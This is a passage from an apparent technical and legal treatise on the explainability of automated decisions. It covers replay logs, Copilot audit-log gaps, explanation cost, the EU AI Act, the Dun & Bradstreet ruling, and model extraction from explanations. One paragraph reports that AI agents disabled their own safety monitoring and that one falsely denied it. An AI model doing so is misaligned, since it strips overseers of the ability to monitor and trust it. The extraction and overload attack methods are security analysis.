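- The evidence exists, but nobody can reach it in time. For example, the supplier that holds the logs may take two months to answer when the deadline for appeals is one month.
- Requests overwhelm the explanation service while the scoring system goes on making decisions.

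An overloaded service may cause only a delay. If the records survive, the lender can extend the deadline and compute the same explanation a week later. Backups can protect against deletion, but they cannot restore evidence that was never recorded.

### What a replay needs

Replaying a decision means running the same model on the same input under the same conditions, so that it gives the same output. Replaying the lender's formula requires very little, but replaying a system built around a language model requires more. Suppose the lender uses an assistant that looks up the lending policy, retrieves the applicant's debts from a credit bureau's software and writes a recommendation. Such systems often choose their words partly at random, and a number called the seed determines the random choices.

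| Missing record | Question that may become unanswerable |
|---|---|
| Exact input | Did the system have the right facts about the applicant? |
| Model version | Did the model in use that day have a fault? |
| Settings, such as the cut-off score | How close was the applicant to approval? |
| Random seed | Why did this run end in a refusal if others end in approval? |
| Retrieved documents | Which version of the policy did the assistant read, and had anyone altered it? |
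| Tool results | What debt did the credit bureau report that day? |

For the first refused applicant, with income 3, debt 4 and three years at the address, the formula gives −3. If the cut-off was 0, the debt had to fall by 1 for approval. If the cut-off was 3, the debt had to fall by 2. Nobody can tell from the score alone which answer is right.

Using the wrong model version can be more misleading. Suppose the lender has since reduced the penalty for each unit of debt from 3 points to 2. Rerunning the application with the new formula gives 6 − 8 + 3 = 1, an approval, so the examiner can see that something has changed. If the new formula had also refused the applicant, but for a different reason, the examiner would not have been able to tell from the result that anything had changed.

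A missing random seed does less damage, because the examiner can run the assistant 100 times and count the refusals. If it refuses in only 30 runs, the applicant has a good argument for an appeal, even though nobody can reconstruct the original run. Even with the seed, a replay may not be exact, because different hardware can round numbers differently.

Some questions can still be answered after a record is lost. Suppose the lender has lost the applicant's years at the address but still has the other two features, the formula and the refusal. The score was −6 plus the missing years, so the applicant must have been at the address for less than 6 years. Compared with the average applicant, debt took 6 points off the score and income took off 2. A short stay could have taken off 3 at most, so debt counted most against the applicant whatever the missing number was. But the fall in debt needed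 for approval could have been anything from just above 0 to 2.

### Gaps in real logs

Organisations often discover that a record is missing only when they need it. *Copilot Broke Your Audit Log, but Microsoft Won’t Tell You*, published in August 2025 by the security training company Pistachio, describes a gap in the audit log of Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that can read a company's files. An audit log records who did what and when. On 4 July 2025, Pistachio's Zack Korman noticed that Copilot sometimes summarised a file without logging that it had read it. Users could cause this by asking Copilot not to include a link to the file in its summary, but it could also happen by accident.

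*Microsoft Fixes Copilot Audit Records* (Office 365 for IT Pros, 2025) reported that the log entry lacked the file's name, and heise online's *AI assistant* described an empty entry. Both reports draw on Korman's account. Stronger confirmation comes from Microsoft, which, according to Pistachio, rated the flaw "important" and scheduled a full fix for 17 August. Microsoft also told Korman it had no plans to inform customers. Another security researcher had reported the problem a year earlier.

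The gap affected the record of retrieved documents, which is one of the records needed for a replay, and made the surviving log harder to interpret. If an entry from before the fix names no file, Copilot may have read none, or it may have read one without recording it. An investigator who knows about the gap can allow for both possibilities, but a customer who doesn't may wrongly take the missing name as evidence that nobody used Copilot to open a confidential file.

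Datadog Security Labs' *Uncovering agent logging gaps in Copilot Studio* (2026) reports that Microsoft's tool for building agents failed to log four kinds of change to agents' configuration in August and September 2025. Someone with editing rights could remove an agent's login requirement, turn off the recording of its conversations and publish the new version without leaving the expected log entries. An investigator might then unknowingly replay the wrong version of the agent.

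Microsoft fixed all four by early October, and Datadog confirmed that the entries appeared. In November, two of them were missing again from Datadog's tests. They later appeared only some of the time, and in March 2026 Microsoft said it could not reproduce the fault. When a fault is intermittent, one successful test does not show that the log is complete. Datadog found the problem by making known changes and checking whether each one appeared in the log. Any organisation can regularly test its own logs this way.

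The system under investigation can also interfere with the evidence. *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (ABC News, October 2026) reported OpenAI's disclosure that agents had weakened the company's internal safety monitoring and that one had falsely denied doing so. Tamper-evident records can show that an entry was later changed, but they cannot supply an entry that the software never wrote.

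### Why explaining costs more than deciding

Even with complete records, computing an explanation can take far longer than making the decision. An exact Shapley calculation has to score every subset of the features, and 20 features have 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 subsets. If one run of the model takes a millisecond, a lender can score an applicant in that time but needs about 17.5 minutes to explain the score. Averaging over 100 reference people instead of using one would take about 29 hours. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) describes exact calculation as generally infeasible above 20 features.

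The general method requires all that computation, but some models allow shortcuts. For the lender's linear formula, each feature's Shapley value is its weight multiplied by its difference from the reference. Debt has a weight of −3 and is 2 above the average, so its Shapley value is −6, which can be calculated without listing any subsets. *On the Computational Tractability of the (Many) Shapley Values* (2025) finds that the difficulty of computing Shapley values depends on the type of model, the version of SHAP and the assumed distribution of the data.

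TreeSHAP is a faster way to compute SHAP explanations for models made of decision trees. In *Beyond Detection Accuracy*, Tolay (2026) timed it on models that detect attacks in network traffic, using 5,000 records with 39 features each. XGBoost builds its trees one after another, each correcting earlier errors, whereas a random forest builds its trees independently.

| Model | Time to classify 5,000 records | Time to explain them | Explanation time ÷ classification time | Explanations per second |
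|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single decision tree | 0.0004 s | 5.6 s | 13,026 | 886 |
| XGBoost | 0.004 s | 1.5 s | 358 | 3,399 |
| Random forest | 0.025 s | 701 s | 28,217 | 7 |

The ratios are so large partly because these models classify records efficiently in bulk. When records were handled one at a time, explaining one took only about 9 to 25 times as long as classifying it. Tolay timed each set of 5,000 explanations just once, so small differences would mean little. But the random forest took 476 times as long as XGBoost, though the two were almost equally accurate.

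A developer who wants explanations to stay available therefore has good reason to consider the resources they require when choosing a model. XGBoost has drawbacks, though. It raised false alarms on 0.46% of ordinary traffic, compared with 0.23% for the random forest, and its explanations changed more when Tolay altered the inputs slightly.

Another way to save time is to explain only some decisions. Tolay tested rules for selecting which cases to explain, using data with equal numbers of attacks and harmless records. Rules that selected about 90% of the attacks the model had missed saved 28–32% of computing time. Selecting about 95% reduced the saving to 15–23%. Explaining only some decisions may suit a security team with limited computing power, but a lender that skipped an applicant's explanation would need to be able to produce it later.

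### Overloading the explanation service

Explanations take longer to compute than decisions, so traffic the scoring system handles easily can overwhelm the explanation service. Suppose a service can produce 7 explanations a second, like Tolay's random forest, and receives 20 requests a second. The queue grows by 13 requests a second and reaches 46,800 after an hour, when a new applicant has to wait almost two hours for an explanation. The same model can classify about 70 individual records a second, so decisions continue normally if they run on separate machines from the explanations.

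This is an ordinary denial-of-service attack, which depends on the number of requests. The lender can limit the damage by accepting only requests linked to a real decision and by storing each explanation instead of recomputing it.

Other attacks use inputs that make a model do much more work than usual on a single request, sometimes without changing its answer. *Deep Learning Latency Attacks and Defenses* (Gu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) surveys these attacks. A monitor that checks only the answers may miss them, and a limit on the number of requests may not stop them. *Driving up Inference Energy on SNNs* (2026) recounts early experiments in which such inputs increased the energy use and response time of language models roughly 30-fold. In a test on a commercial translation service, one input raised the response time from about a millisecond to several seconds.

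None of these attacks was aimed at an explanation service. Gu and colleagues discuss targets including object detectors, language models and agents. Pachl and colleagues' review of more than 70 papers covers attacks that alter explanations and attacks that exploit them, but has no category for overload. The threat to explanation services is therefore an inference from the computation they require and from attacks on other systems. The inference is plausible because the altered copies of an input that LIME runs through the model might also be slow to process, which would multiply the extra computation. How often this would happen is an open question.

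Gu and colleagues recommend limiting the work that enters a computationally heavy stage, because limiting the results that leave it may come too late. For example, showing an applicant only the five most important features saves almost no time if the software has already computed all 20. Running the model fewer times does save time, but with sampling methods it also makes the explanation less precise, and Hwang and colleagues' results show that small changes in SHAP values can reorder the features.

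*Securing AI Systems* (2025) describes a stricter safeguard, which stops any computation that exceeds a limit and returns an error. This keeps the service running for everyone else, but the person whose request hits the limit gets no explanation. A fraudster might prefer that outcome if an analyst would otherwise have used the explanation to investigate a suspicious payment. After an error, the system should therefore queue the case for slower processing, with the records needed to replay it.

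### Rules on what to record

ETSI's specification on explicability treats run-time evidence as a separate service of the system. The documentation must list the events the system logs, and each log entry must show what triggered the event. ETSI also recommends naming the party responsible for dealing with the event's effects. The recommended entries cover the time, software versions, hardware and data, which is much of the information needed to replay a decision. But the specification does not explicitly mention random seeds or the settings of an explanation method, so a lender that wants to replay decisions should log those too.

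Article 12 of the European Union's AI Act requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must help people identify risks and substantial modifications, and monitor the system in use. The article does not list the data to record for most systems, but logs for remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd, must include the start and end of each use, the database searched, the input data that produced a match and the people who verified the result. This list omits the model version and the inputs that produced no match.

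Article 19 requires providers, the companies that supply high-risk systems, to keep the logs under their control for at least six months, or longer if the system's purpose calls for it. Other laws, especially data protection law, can change this period. The appliedAI Institute notes that deployers, the organisations that use the systems, must also keep logs for at least six months, with special provisions for financial institutions. Six months may be too short for someone who discovers a year later that an incorrect debt figure led to a refusal.

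These duties do not apply yet. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), an amending regulation that took effect on 27 July 2026, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses listed in Annex III of the Act, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products covered by the safety laws in Annex I. The delay affects lenders like the one in the example, since the National Law Review lists credit assessment among the uses moved from August 2026 to December 2027.

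Following ETSI's specification will not automatically satisfy the Act. In a separate report, ETSI (2025) explains that following a harmonised standard creates a presumption of compliance, and that a standard is harmonised only if the EU has specifically requested it and cited it in its Official Journal. A technical specification does not have that status just because a standards body published it.

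### Do more records create more to steal?

The more evidence an organization keeps, the more an intruder can steal. A full replay record contains the applicant's income and debt and perhaps the text of private documents. Keeping only the explanation isn't safe either, because *Feature Inference Attack on Shapley Values* (2024) shows that attackers can reconstruct private features from stolen explanation reports. ETSI recommends a "principle of least persistence" for the use of any asset, which is a reason not to keep everything indefinitely.

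Splunk's *Getting Started With Copilot Log Analysis for Security in Microsoft 365* explains that Microsoft leaves the text of prompts and responses out of its audit log for privacy and security reasons. The log can therefore work as intended and still not contain enough information to replay an answer. Investigators have to look for the text in a separate system with its own access controls.

The objection is strongest for inputs, retrieved documents and tool results, which often contain personal data, and much weaker for model versions, settings and seeds. A lender can store one copy of each model and record only its version number with each decision. The stored models need protection, since they may be trade secrets and may reveal something about their training data. But deleting a model would make every decision it produced harder to explain, while deleting one applicant's file affects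 only that applicant's case.

Limited storage is rarely a good reason for a lender to record less about its decisions. At 2 kilobytes each, a thousand decisions a day would take up about 0.7 gigabytes a year. ETSI's warning that detailed records could overload a system applies more to telecommunications networks, which may make decisions far faster, or to assistants that read long documents.

A reasonable compromise is to keep the personal parts of the record, encrypted and separate from the rest, until the period for appeals has passed. The lender can also give each applicant a copy of their own input with the decision. An applicant who challenges the decision later would then have evidence the lender no longer holds, but would still need a way to prove the copy was genuine.

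## Secrecy, stolen models and the right to an explanation

An intruder who copies a lender's records without gaining the ability to alter them does not undermine past explanations. The evidence is unchanged, so any explanation that passed the inference test before the breach still passes.

But the lender has to be sure that the intruder could only read files. It has good evidence of that if the intruder's account had no permission to edit them, but not if it was an administrator's account, even if the intruder seems to have used it only for copying. Later explanations are also less secure, because a thief can use the stolen information.

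### What a thief can do with a copy

Forging an explanation usually takes full knowledge of the model, which a stolen copy provides. The thief can try thousands of altered scans in private and send the hospital only the one that works, so the hospital's log shows a single ordinary request. After a theft, an investigator can therefore infer very little from a lack of repeated probing, which would otherwise be some evidence that nobody had crafted the input.

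Retraining the model from scratch may make inputs prepared on the stolen copy useless, since Noppel's forgeries did not carry over between networks trained in the same way. But he tested only one network design, and an investigator would still have to suspect inputs that arrived between the theft and the retraining.

Intruders can also copy passwords and the keys that organisations use to sign documents. A digital signature shows only that the signer held the key. If a thief copies the lender's key in May, they can sign a letter that blames a refusal on income and date it March. The lender can then claim that a genuine letter is forged, and an applicant may be unable to prove otherwise. Cancelling the key protects later letters, but for earlier ones the applicant needs independent evidence of the date, such as an email that arrived in March. Stealing a key changes no records, but it lets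 the thief create false ones, so investigators must consider more possible changes.

### Applicants who know the rule

A stolen formula may also reach applicants, who can then change the features it uses without changing what those features were meant to indicate. The lender counts years at an address because people who stay in one place have tended to repay loans. The refused applicant, with income 3, debt 4 and three years at the address, needs three more points and could get them in several ways.

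| Change before reapplying | New score | What is different in reality |
|---|---|---|
| Pay off one unit of debt | 0 | The applicant owes less |
| Move one unit of debt into a partner's name | 0 | The household owes as much as before |
| Give a parent's address, registered for six years | 0 | Nothing |

All three lead to approval. With the parent's address, the Shapley values are −2 for income, −6 for debt and +3 for years at the address. They are faithful to the model, but the lender would wrongly conclude from them that this applicant has a settled life. This explanation also misses the cause, since it leaves out why the model received a 6.

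Strategic classification is the study of decision rules for people who know the rule and can change their features at some cost. *Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2016) models this as a game in which a lender publishes a rule and each applicant then makes whatever changes are worth the cost. For one broad class of cost functions, the paper gives an efficient method for finding a rule whose error is as close as desired to the lowest possible, even though everyone knows the rule. For cost functions in general, it proves that finding even an approximately optimal rule is computationally intractable.

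In the loan example, suppose every applicant can gain up to three points by using a relative's address, at no cost. The lender allows for this by raising the cut-off from 0 to 3. If everyone games the rule, the lender approves the same people as before, since only those with a true score of at least 0 can reach 3. But an honest applicant with a true score of 1 is now refused. "You scored 1 and needed 3" is a correct explanation, but the lender added those three points to the cut-off because it expects other applicants to game the rule.

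Keeping the rule secret can make the lender's decisions less accurate, as Ghalme, Nair and colleagues (2021) show in *Strategic Classification in the Dark*. They define the "price of opacity" as the extra prediction error that comes from hiding a rule designed to withstand gaming, and they give conditions under which it is positive. In the example, if the lender hides the new cut-off, an applicant with a true score of 1 may believe that 0 is still enough and change nothing, in which case the lender refuses someone it meant to approve.

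There is much more theory than evidence about real applicants. *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning* (Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight, 2020) reports a large field experiment in Kenya in which rules that accounted for how hard behaviour is to manipulate outperformed standard ones. This is evidence that people respond to such rules. However, the experiment concerned phone use, which is easier to change than a debt recorded by a credit bureau. How often loan applicants game a lender's formula, and how much secrecy reduces this, is still largely guesswork.

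### Secrecy as a defence

Organisations respond to these risks by withholding information. They claim formulas as trade secrets, restrict who can test a model, and make its outputs less precise. Some language model developers also hide the reasoning a model writes before it answers. These measures withhold evidence from honest recipients as well as attackers, so recipients can rule out fewer accounts of the decision, and fewer questions pass the inference test.

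Blurring can distort an explanation as well as weaken it. Suppose the lender rounds published scores to the nearest 5, so the applicant's −3 appears as −5. An outsider running LIME separately tests adding one unit of income, removing one unit of debt and adding one year at the address. The true scores are −1, 0 and −2, but all three appear as 0. Each change appears to add five points, so the features look equally important, although their real weights are 2, −3 and 1.

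Someone with more freedom to experiment can avoid this error. Raising income by 10 gives a true score of 17, which is published as 15. The published score has risen by 20, and dividing that by 10 gives the correct weight of 2. Rounding therefore confuses an applicant with few attempts more than it confuses an attacker with many.

Query limits chosen to stop copying cause a similar problem for auditors, who may then find only the most widespread discrimination. At the rates Le Merrer and Trédan measured in their credit models, an auditor allowed only 50 comparisons would have an 89% chance of finding at least one altered decision by changing all four forbidden features, but a 13% chance by changing only sex and marital status.

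### The ruling in Dun & Bradstreet Austria

European law limits how far an organisation can take this defence. The main authority is *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22), which the Court of Justice of the European Union decided on 27 February 2025. A mobile phone operator had refused a woman, known in the case as CK, a contract costing €10 a month because an automated assessment by the credit-scoring company Dun & Bradstreet Austria found that she was not creditworthy enough.

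Austria's data protection authority ordered the company to give CK meaningful information about the logic of the assessment. The company went to court, arguing that a trade secret exempted it from telling her more. It had given her a score and stated that certain socio-demographic data had been "given equal weighting". In October 2019, a federal court found this insufficient. The City of Vienna was responsible for enforcing the decision but declined to do so, although the company had disclosed nothing further.

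CK sued again, and the Vienna court appointed an expert to work out what she needed. The expert concluded that she needed the personal data used, the mathematical formula, the value she had received for each factor, and the intervals within which different data received the same value. The company would also have to supply a list of scores calculated under the same rule in the six months before and after hers, so that she could check all this.

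The court had good reason to want such a check, because the information the company gave CK indicated that her credit standing was very good, yet she had been denied a €10 contract because of the actual assessment. Either the company had explained a different calculation from the one it used, or its explanation left out something important.

The case concerned Article 15(1)(h) of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's data protection law. It entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in decisions that are based solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects. The Court of Justice of the European Union held that this is a genuine right to an explanation, whose main purpose is to let people express their views and contest the decision. However complex the system is, the organisation must explain concisely and intelligibly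 the "procedure and principles actually applied" to the person's data. According to the court's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the person must be able to understand which of their data the system used and how.

A complex mathematical formula alone would not be enough, nor would a detailed description of every step, because neither is concise and intelligible. The Court suggested that it could be enough to tell CK how far different personal data would have changed the result, which is close to a counterfactual explanation. The Court added that the company had to explain any difference between the result it gave CK and the one it actually used.

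The words "actually applied" make faithfulness a legal requirement. A lender would break the law if it explained a harmless substitute instead of its real model, or if it used postcodes and left them out of its account of the data. CK is therefore entitled to a faithful explanation, but not necessarily to the evidence she would need to tell whether she has received one. The Vienna court had asked whether the information must be full enough for the person to check that it is accurate. The Court's answer includes no such requirement and does not adopt the expert's list. It mentions only a separate right to check the personal data themselves.

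### How courts weigh trade secrets

Under EU law, a trade secret is information that is not generally known in the relevant circles, that has commercial value because it is secret, and that its holder has taken reasonable steps to keep secret. A lender's formula could easily qualify. The Court of Justice accepted that the right of access has to be balanced against such secrets and other people's personal data, but it did not let the organisation strike that balance itself.

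An organisation that considers the information protected must hand it to the data protection authority or a court, which balances the interests case by case to decide how much the applicant may see. Disclosure can be full or partial, but the applicant should not be refused all information. Austrian law had generally excluded access whenever it would compromise a trade secret, but the Court ruled that EU law does not allow such a blanket exclusion.

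This procedure gives the applicant an examiner who can see the evidence. The Vienna court had raised the idea that an authority could use this access to check the company's explanation as well as its secrecy claim. The ruling requires the balancing but does not specify how to test the explanation, so a court that reads the formula without running it on CK's data might miss a discrepancy.

Metikoš (2025), in *Dun & Bradstreet*, calls the ruling a "Pyrrhic victory" for people who want to contest AI decisions. He objects that it excludes in-depth technical information and introduces a burdensome balancing procedure. Leaving out technical detail does little harm to an applicant who could not use a million network weights anyway, but it hinders an expert testing the explanation on their behalf. The complaint about the burden is stronger, because the Court ruled more than five years after an Austrian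 court had first decided in CK's favour, and the case then had to return to Vienna.

### Article 86 of the AI Act

The GDPR right may not apply when a loan officer reads the model's score and then makes the decision personally. Article 86 of the AI Act is meant to cover such cases. According to the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 86*, it covers most of the high-risk systems listed in Annex III, including those used for credit scoring. It applies when an organisation bases a decision on such a system's output and the decision has legal or similarly significant effects that the affected person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. That person can then obtain "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and the main elements of the decision.

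Article 86 applies only where other EU law does not already provide a right to an explanation, and EU or national law can create exceptions. AlgoSoc argues that it may therefore have limited practical effect alongside the GDPR. The European Consumer Organisation (BEUC) sees the Article 86 and GDPR rights as complementary. Its *Consumers’ right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026) argues that the Court's account of a meaningful explanation should guide Article 86 too, and that people need enough information to recognise a breach of the Act and complain about it.

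The Digital Omnibus, formally the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), neither amended nor postponed Article 86, so the article has applied since 2 August 2026. A&O Shearman's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) gives that date for the remaining provisions that the Omnibus did not postpone. But the rules that classify Annex III systems as high-risk do not apply until 2 December 2027. A credit applicant could argue that the right to an explanation already exists, because Annex III lists credit scoring. A lender could reply that no such system is legally high-risk yet.

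The amended Article 111 helps the lender. If a high-risk system is in service before the high-risk rules take effect, the Act generally applies to its operators only if its design changes significantly from that date on. This exemption covers every credit-scoring system in use today, so applicants can probably enforce little under Article 86 before December 2027. The exemption has no end date for a private lender that keeps its old design, but systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. It is unclear whether monthly retraining would count as a significant design change.

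Tech Policy Press' *EU's AI Act Delays Let High-Risk Systems Dodge Oversight*, written before the Omnibus became law, calls this treatment of older systems a structural gap. In June 2026, IAPP's *A view from Brussels* reported that the European Commission and the EU's data protection authorities were preparing joint guidelines on how the GDPR and the AI Act fit together, which could be final by the end of the year. For now, the GDPR is the safer basis for a request.

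### Whom secrecy protects

There is a reasonable case for some secrecy. A lender that paid to develop a good formula does not want a competitor to copy it, and explanations can make copying easier. Gaming also hurts honest borrowers if the lender responds by raising the cut-off. The case is strongest for fraud detection, where the people who would gain most from learning the rule are those it is meant to catch. The AI Act makes some allowance for this by leaving systems that detect financial fraud out of the credit-scoring entry in Annex III.

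Secrecy also protects bad decisions. BEUC argues that people cannot challenge errors or discrimination if they cannot see why a decision was made, and that companies are less likely to use unfair criteria if they might have to disclose them. CK's case supports the point about errors. The decision to refuse her plainly contradicted the favourable information about her, but years of litigation had not produced an explanation.

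The two sides conflict less than they appear to, because the risk of gaming differs from feature to feature. Telling applicants that debt counts against them may lead some to pay it off, which is what the lender wants. Telling them that years at an address count may lead some to give someone else's address, so the lender has a better reason to be vague about the exact weight, or to check addresses. Applicants can't change their age or ethnicity, so the fear of gaming doesn't justify hiding a lender's use of either.

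A theft also weakens the case for secrecy. Once a thief is selling the formula, withholding it mostly disadvantages applicants who won't buy stolen information. If the thief publishes the formula and it becomes generally known, it may no longer legally qualify as a trade secret. Applicants could then run their own figures through it. If the published copy is genuine and the lender has not changed its model since, they might be better able to check the lender's explanation than before the breach.

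## How explanations help others copy a model

The explanations that the lender sends to applicants can contain enough information for a competitor to reconstruct the lender's formula without breaking in. Building a copy of a model from its answers is called model extraction. Some attackers want a copy accurate enough to use or sell, while others want one that agrees with the original as often as possible, including its mistakes, so they can prepare attacks on the original in private. *Privacy Risks and Preservation Methods in Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2025) adds that a copied model can then leak personal data.

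### One gradient and one score

A decision alone shows only which side of the lender's cut-off an applicant falls on. A score is more informative, and an explanation usually contains at least one number for each feature. The lender's formula has three weights and a constant, which is 0. The number of applications an outsider needs to recover the formula depends on what the lender sends back.

| The lender returns | Applications needed |
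|---|---|
| Score and gradient | 1 |
| Score and Shapley values, with a known reference | 1, if the applicant differs from the reference in every feature |
| Score only | 4 |
| Decision only | Many, and the result is approximate |

The gradient (2, −3, 1) is the list of weights. For the refused applicant, the weighted inputs add up to 6 − 12 + 3 = −3, which is the applicant's score, so the constant is 0. The Shapley values (−2, −6, 0) reveal nearly as much. Dividing each one by the applicant's difference from the average gives a weight of 2 for income and −3 for debt. The weight for years at the address can't be recovered this way because the applicant was average on that input.

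*Model Reconstruction from Model Explanations* (Milli, Schmidt and colleagues, 2018) extended this to neural networks with one layer of ReLU units. The attacker looks for places where the gradient jumps. Suppose the lender subtracted 6 points instead of 3 for each unit of debt above 5. The gradient for debt would be −3 below that level and −6 above it. The difference, −3, is the weight of the extra rule. The attacker could locate the 5 by taking two applications with different gradients and repeatedly halving the distance between them. In a ReLU network, each hidden unit causes one such jump, so an attacker can recover the units one at a time.

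Milli and colleagues prove that about h·log h gradient queries are enough, with high probability, to copy a network with d inputs and h hidden units. Without gradients, copying it takes at least on the order of d·h queries, because the network has roughly d·h weights and each query returns only one number. The proof for gradient queries requires that no hidden unit's weights be a linear combination of the others', which rules out networks with more hidden units than inputs.

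Their experiments also covered larger networks. On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, a copy of a small image network took 10 gradient queries to reach 95% accuracy, compared with 1,000 when queries returned only the network's outputs. For two much deeper networks trained on colour photographs, gradients cut the number of queries only about tenfold. Gradients helped very little when the attacker's copy of one of these networks used the other's design.

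Smoothing the gradients with SmoothGrad made practically no difference to how easily the model could be copied, although it does make explanations harder to manipulate through altered inputs.

### Why counterfactuals give away the boundary

Few lenders would send applicants a gradient, but many might send a counterfactual. A counterfactual is useful to both applicants and copiers because it lies on or just across the model's decision boundary, the set of inputs where its decision flips. A refusal at a debt of 4 shows only that the boundary is somewhere below 4. A counterfactual immediately places it at 3, while finding it to within 0.01 from decisions alone would take about nine more applications, each halving the remaining range.

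Aïvodji, Bolot and Gambs (2020), in *Model extraction from counterfactual explanations*, were the first to test how much counterfactuals help an attacker copy a model. They sent made-up or real profiles to a neural network, collected each decision and its counterfactual, and trained a copy on both. Each counterfactual had the opposite decision, so the copy learned from equal numbers of approvals and refusals. On the Adult census data, where the task is to predict who earns more than $50,000, they varied what the attacker knew about the people in the data.

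| The attacker's knowledge | Queries | Agreement with the original |
|---|---|---|
| A sample of similar people, with counterfactuals | 1,000 | 94–95% |
| Only how common each feature value is, with counterfactuals | 1,000 | About 93% |
| Nothing about the data, with counterfactuals | 1,000 | 84–86% |
| A sample of similar people, decisions only | 8,059 | 81% |

Knowing the network's design made no significant difference. Several varied counterfactuals per query produced better copies than a single one, but they also give an applicant more options.

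The decisions-only copy is a weak baseline, though. It was right for 76.06% of people, but about 76% of people in this data set earn $50,000 or less, so a copy that always gave that answer would have done as well. A more careful attacker without explanations could probably have beaten 81%. The experiment is good evidence that counterfactuals are enough to make a close copy, but it probably overstates how much they add over decisions alone.

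Counterfactuals can also mislead someone copying a model. If the copier knows only that the model refuses a debt of 4 and approves a debt of 3, the copy might put the boundary halfway between, at 3.5. *Model Reconstruction Using Counterfactual Explanations* (Dissanayake and Dutta, 2024) analyses how the boundary shifts in this way and proposes ways to correct it. An earlier remedy was to ask for the counterfactual of the counterfactual. For the applicant at 3, this would be a debt just above 3, so the copier would know that the boundary lies between the two.

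### Exact copies

For simple models, counterfactuals can yield a copy that makes the same decision on every possible input. *Linear Model Extraction via Factual and Counterfactual Queries* (Otto, Kurtz and colleagues, 2026) shows that for linear rules like the lender's, the number of counterfactuals needed depends on how the software measures the distance between inputs.

If the explanation method uses ordinary straight-line distance, one counterfactual is enough to copy the model. The nearest approval to the refused applicant at (3, 4, 3) is roughly (3.43, 3.36, 3.21). The three changes, +0.43, −0.64 and +0.21, are in the ratio 2 : −3 : 1, the same as the weights. The approved point lies on the boundary, which fixes the cut-off. An attacker still can't tell whether the weights are 2, −3 and 1 or twice as large, but both versions make identical decisions.

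If the software instead adds up the sizes of the changes, the nearest approval changes only debt, to 3. That reveals one point on the boundary and shows that no feature has a larger weight than debt. With p features, Otto and colleagues prove that p + 1 counterfactuals suffice for measures of this kind, provided the first query does not happen to fall on the boundary. For the lender that makes four, although three well-chosen refusals would do:

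| Income | Debt | Years at address | Debt needed for approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| 6 | 6 | 3 | 5 |
| 3 | 5 | 6 | 4 |

Three more units of income allow two more units of debt, so income has two-thirds as much weight as debt. Three more years at the address allow one more unit of debt, so years at the address have one-third as much.

"Reduce your debt to 3" is also much easier to follow than a list of three small changes. The more practical explanation in this case also reveals less about the model, although Aïvodji and colleagues expect a trade-off between explanations that help applicants and ones that protect the model.

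Otto and colleagues also studied robust counterfactuals, which leave a safety margin so that a small change in the applicant's circumstances won't undo the approval. To copy the model from these, someone needs an ordinary decision as well as each counterfactual, which doubles the number of answers needed from the model. But this gives little protection, because a lender sends the decision with the explanation anyway.

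The proofs assume that every feature can take any value, that no feature is fixed, and that the software always finds the nearest counterfactual. In real applications, some features are categories, such as type of employment, and others, such as age, can't be changed. Practical software also often returns a counterfactual that is close but not the nearest. Each of these differences would make exact copying harder, though Otto and colleagues do not work out by how much.

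Decision trees and random forests are more complicated, but *From Counterfactuals to Trees* (Khouna, Ferry and Vidal, 2025) presents an algorithm that can also copy them exactly. The algorithm starts by querying the model at the centre of the input space. If the nearest counterfactual changes debt to 3, the tree must have a cut-off at 3, so the algorithm splits the space in two there. It repeats this process in each part and stops when a part contains no counterfactual, because the model gives the same answer everywhere in that part.

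Under the worst-case formula, the maximum number of queries rises from 241 for two features with ten cut-offs each to 322,101 for five such features. The algorithm also needs a service that finds the nearest counterfactual within any region the attacker chooses, such as incomes between 3 and 4. Magara, Zhang and colleagues (2026) object in *CUTPURSE*, a study of how much explanations help copiers, that deployed services rarely offer this. The result is best read as a warning against building such a service.

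### Five ways to obtain an explanation

These attacks assume that the attacker asks for an explanation and the service provides one. *SoK: Privacy Attacks on Machine Learning via Explainable AI* (Oksuz, Halimi and Ayday, 2026) covers 25 studies of attacks that use explanations, 13 of them on model extraction, and identifies five ways attackers obtain the explanations.

| How the attacker gets it | Example | Main safeguard |
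|---|---|---|
| The service releases it | A competitor applies for a loan and reads the reasons | Less detail, and limits tied to identity |
| The attacker derives it | A competitor runs LIME on the lender's published scores | Restricting the scores too |
| It reaches the attacker second-hand | Someone steals or shares another applicant's letter | Protecting stored explanations |
| The attacker has inside access | An employee uses the developers' diagnostic tools | Restricting those tools |
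| The operator publishes a general explanation | The lender posts a short rule list that approximates its model | Testing it before publication |

This is more informative than calling an attack "black-box" or "white-box". A lender can keep its weights secret and still run a service that returns gradients. Calling an attack on that service "black-box" would suggest a weak attacker, even though one query could reveal the whole formula.

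Turning off the explanation service stops only the first route in the table. Anyone who can get scores for altered applications can still estimate a gradient by changing one feature at a time. A published rule list is the hardest to control, because the lender can't take it back or limit how often people consult it. The reasoning that language models write out can also serve as training material for a copy.

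### How much does the explanation add?

A successful attack that uses explanations does not show that the explanations made it succeed. Oksuz and colleagues therefore define marginal leakage:

marginal leakage = success with the explanation − success without it

To measure how much explanations help an attacker copy a model, researchers can compare attacks with and without them. The attacker must have the same background knowledge in both cases. Researchers could allow the same number of queries and compare how often each copy agrees with the original model, or they could fix the level of agreement and count how many queries the explanations save.

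In the loan example, how much more an explanation reveals about the model depends on what else the lender returns. If applicants already receive exact scores, a gradient reduces the number of applications needed to copy the model from four to one. If they receive only decisions, a gradient replaces a long search. A lender that gives out precise scores therefore gains little secrecy by withholding explanations.

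Few studies fairly compare attacks with and without explanations, because new attacks often also change the search strategy or the copy's design. Oksuz and colleagues single out one study that trained copies of image networks with and without explanations but otherwise in the same way. Explanations raised accuracy by up to 1.25 and 1.53 percentage points on two simple sets of images, and by up to 9.25 and 7.45 points on two harder ones. Another study with a closely matched comparison copied a network without starting from any real photographs. Gradients cut the queries needed for 81% accuracy from 20 million to 2.5 million, though 2.5 million queries is still a conspicuous number.

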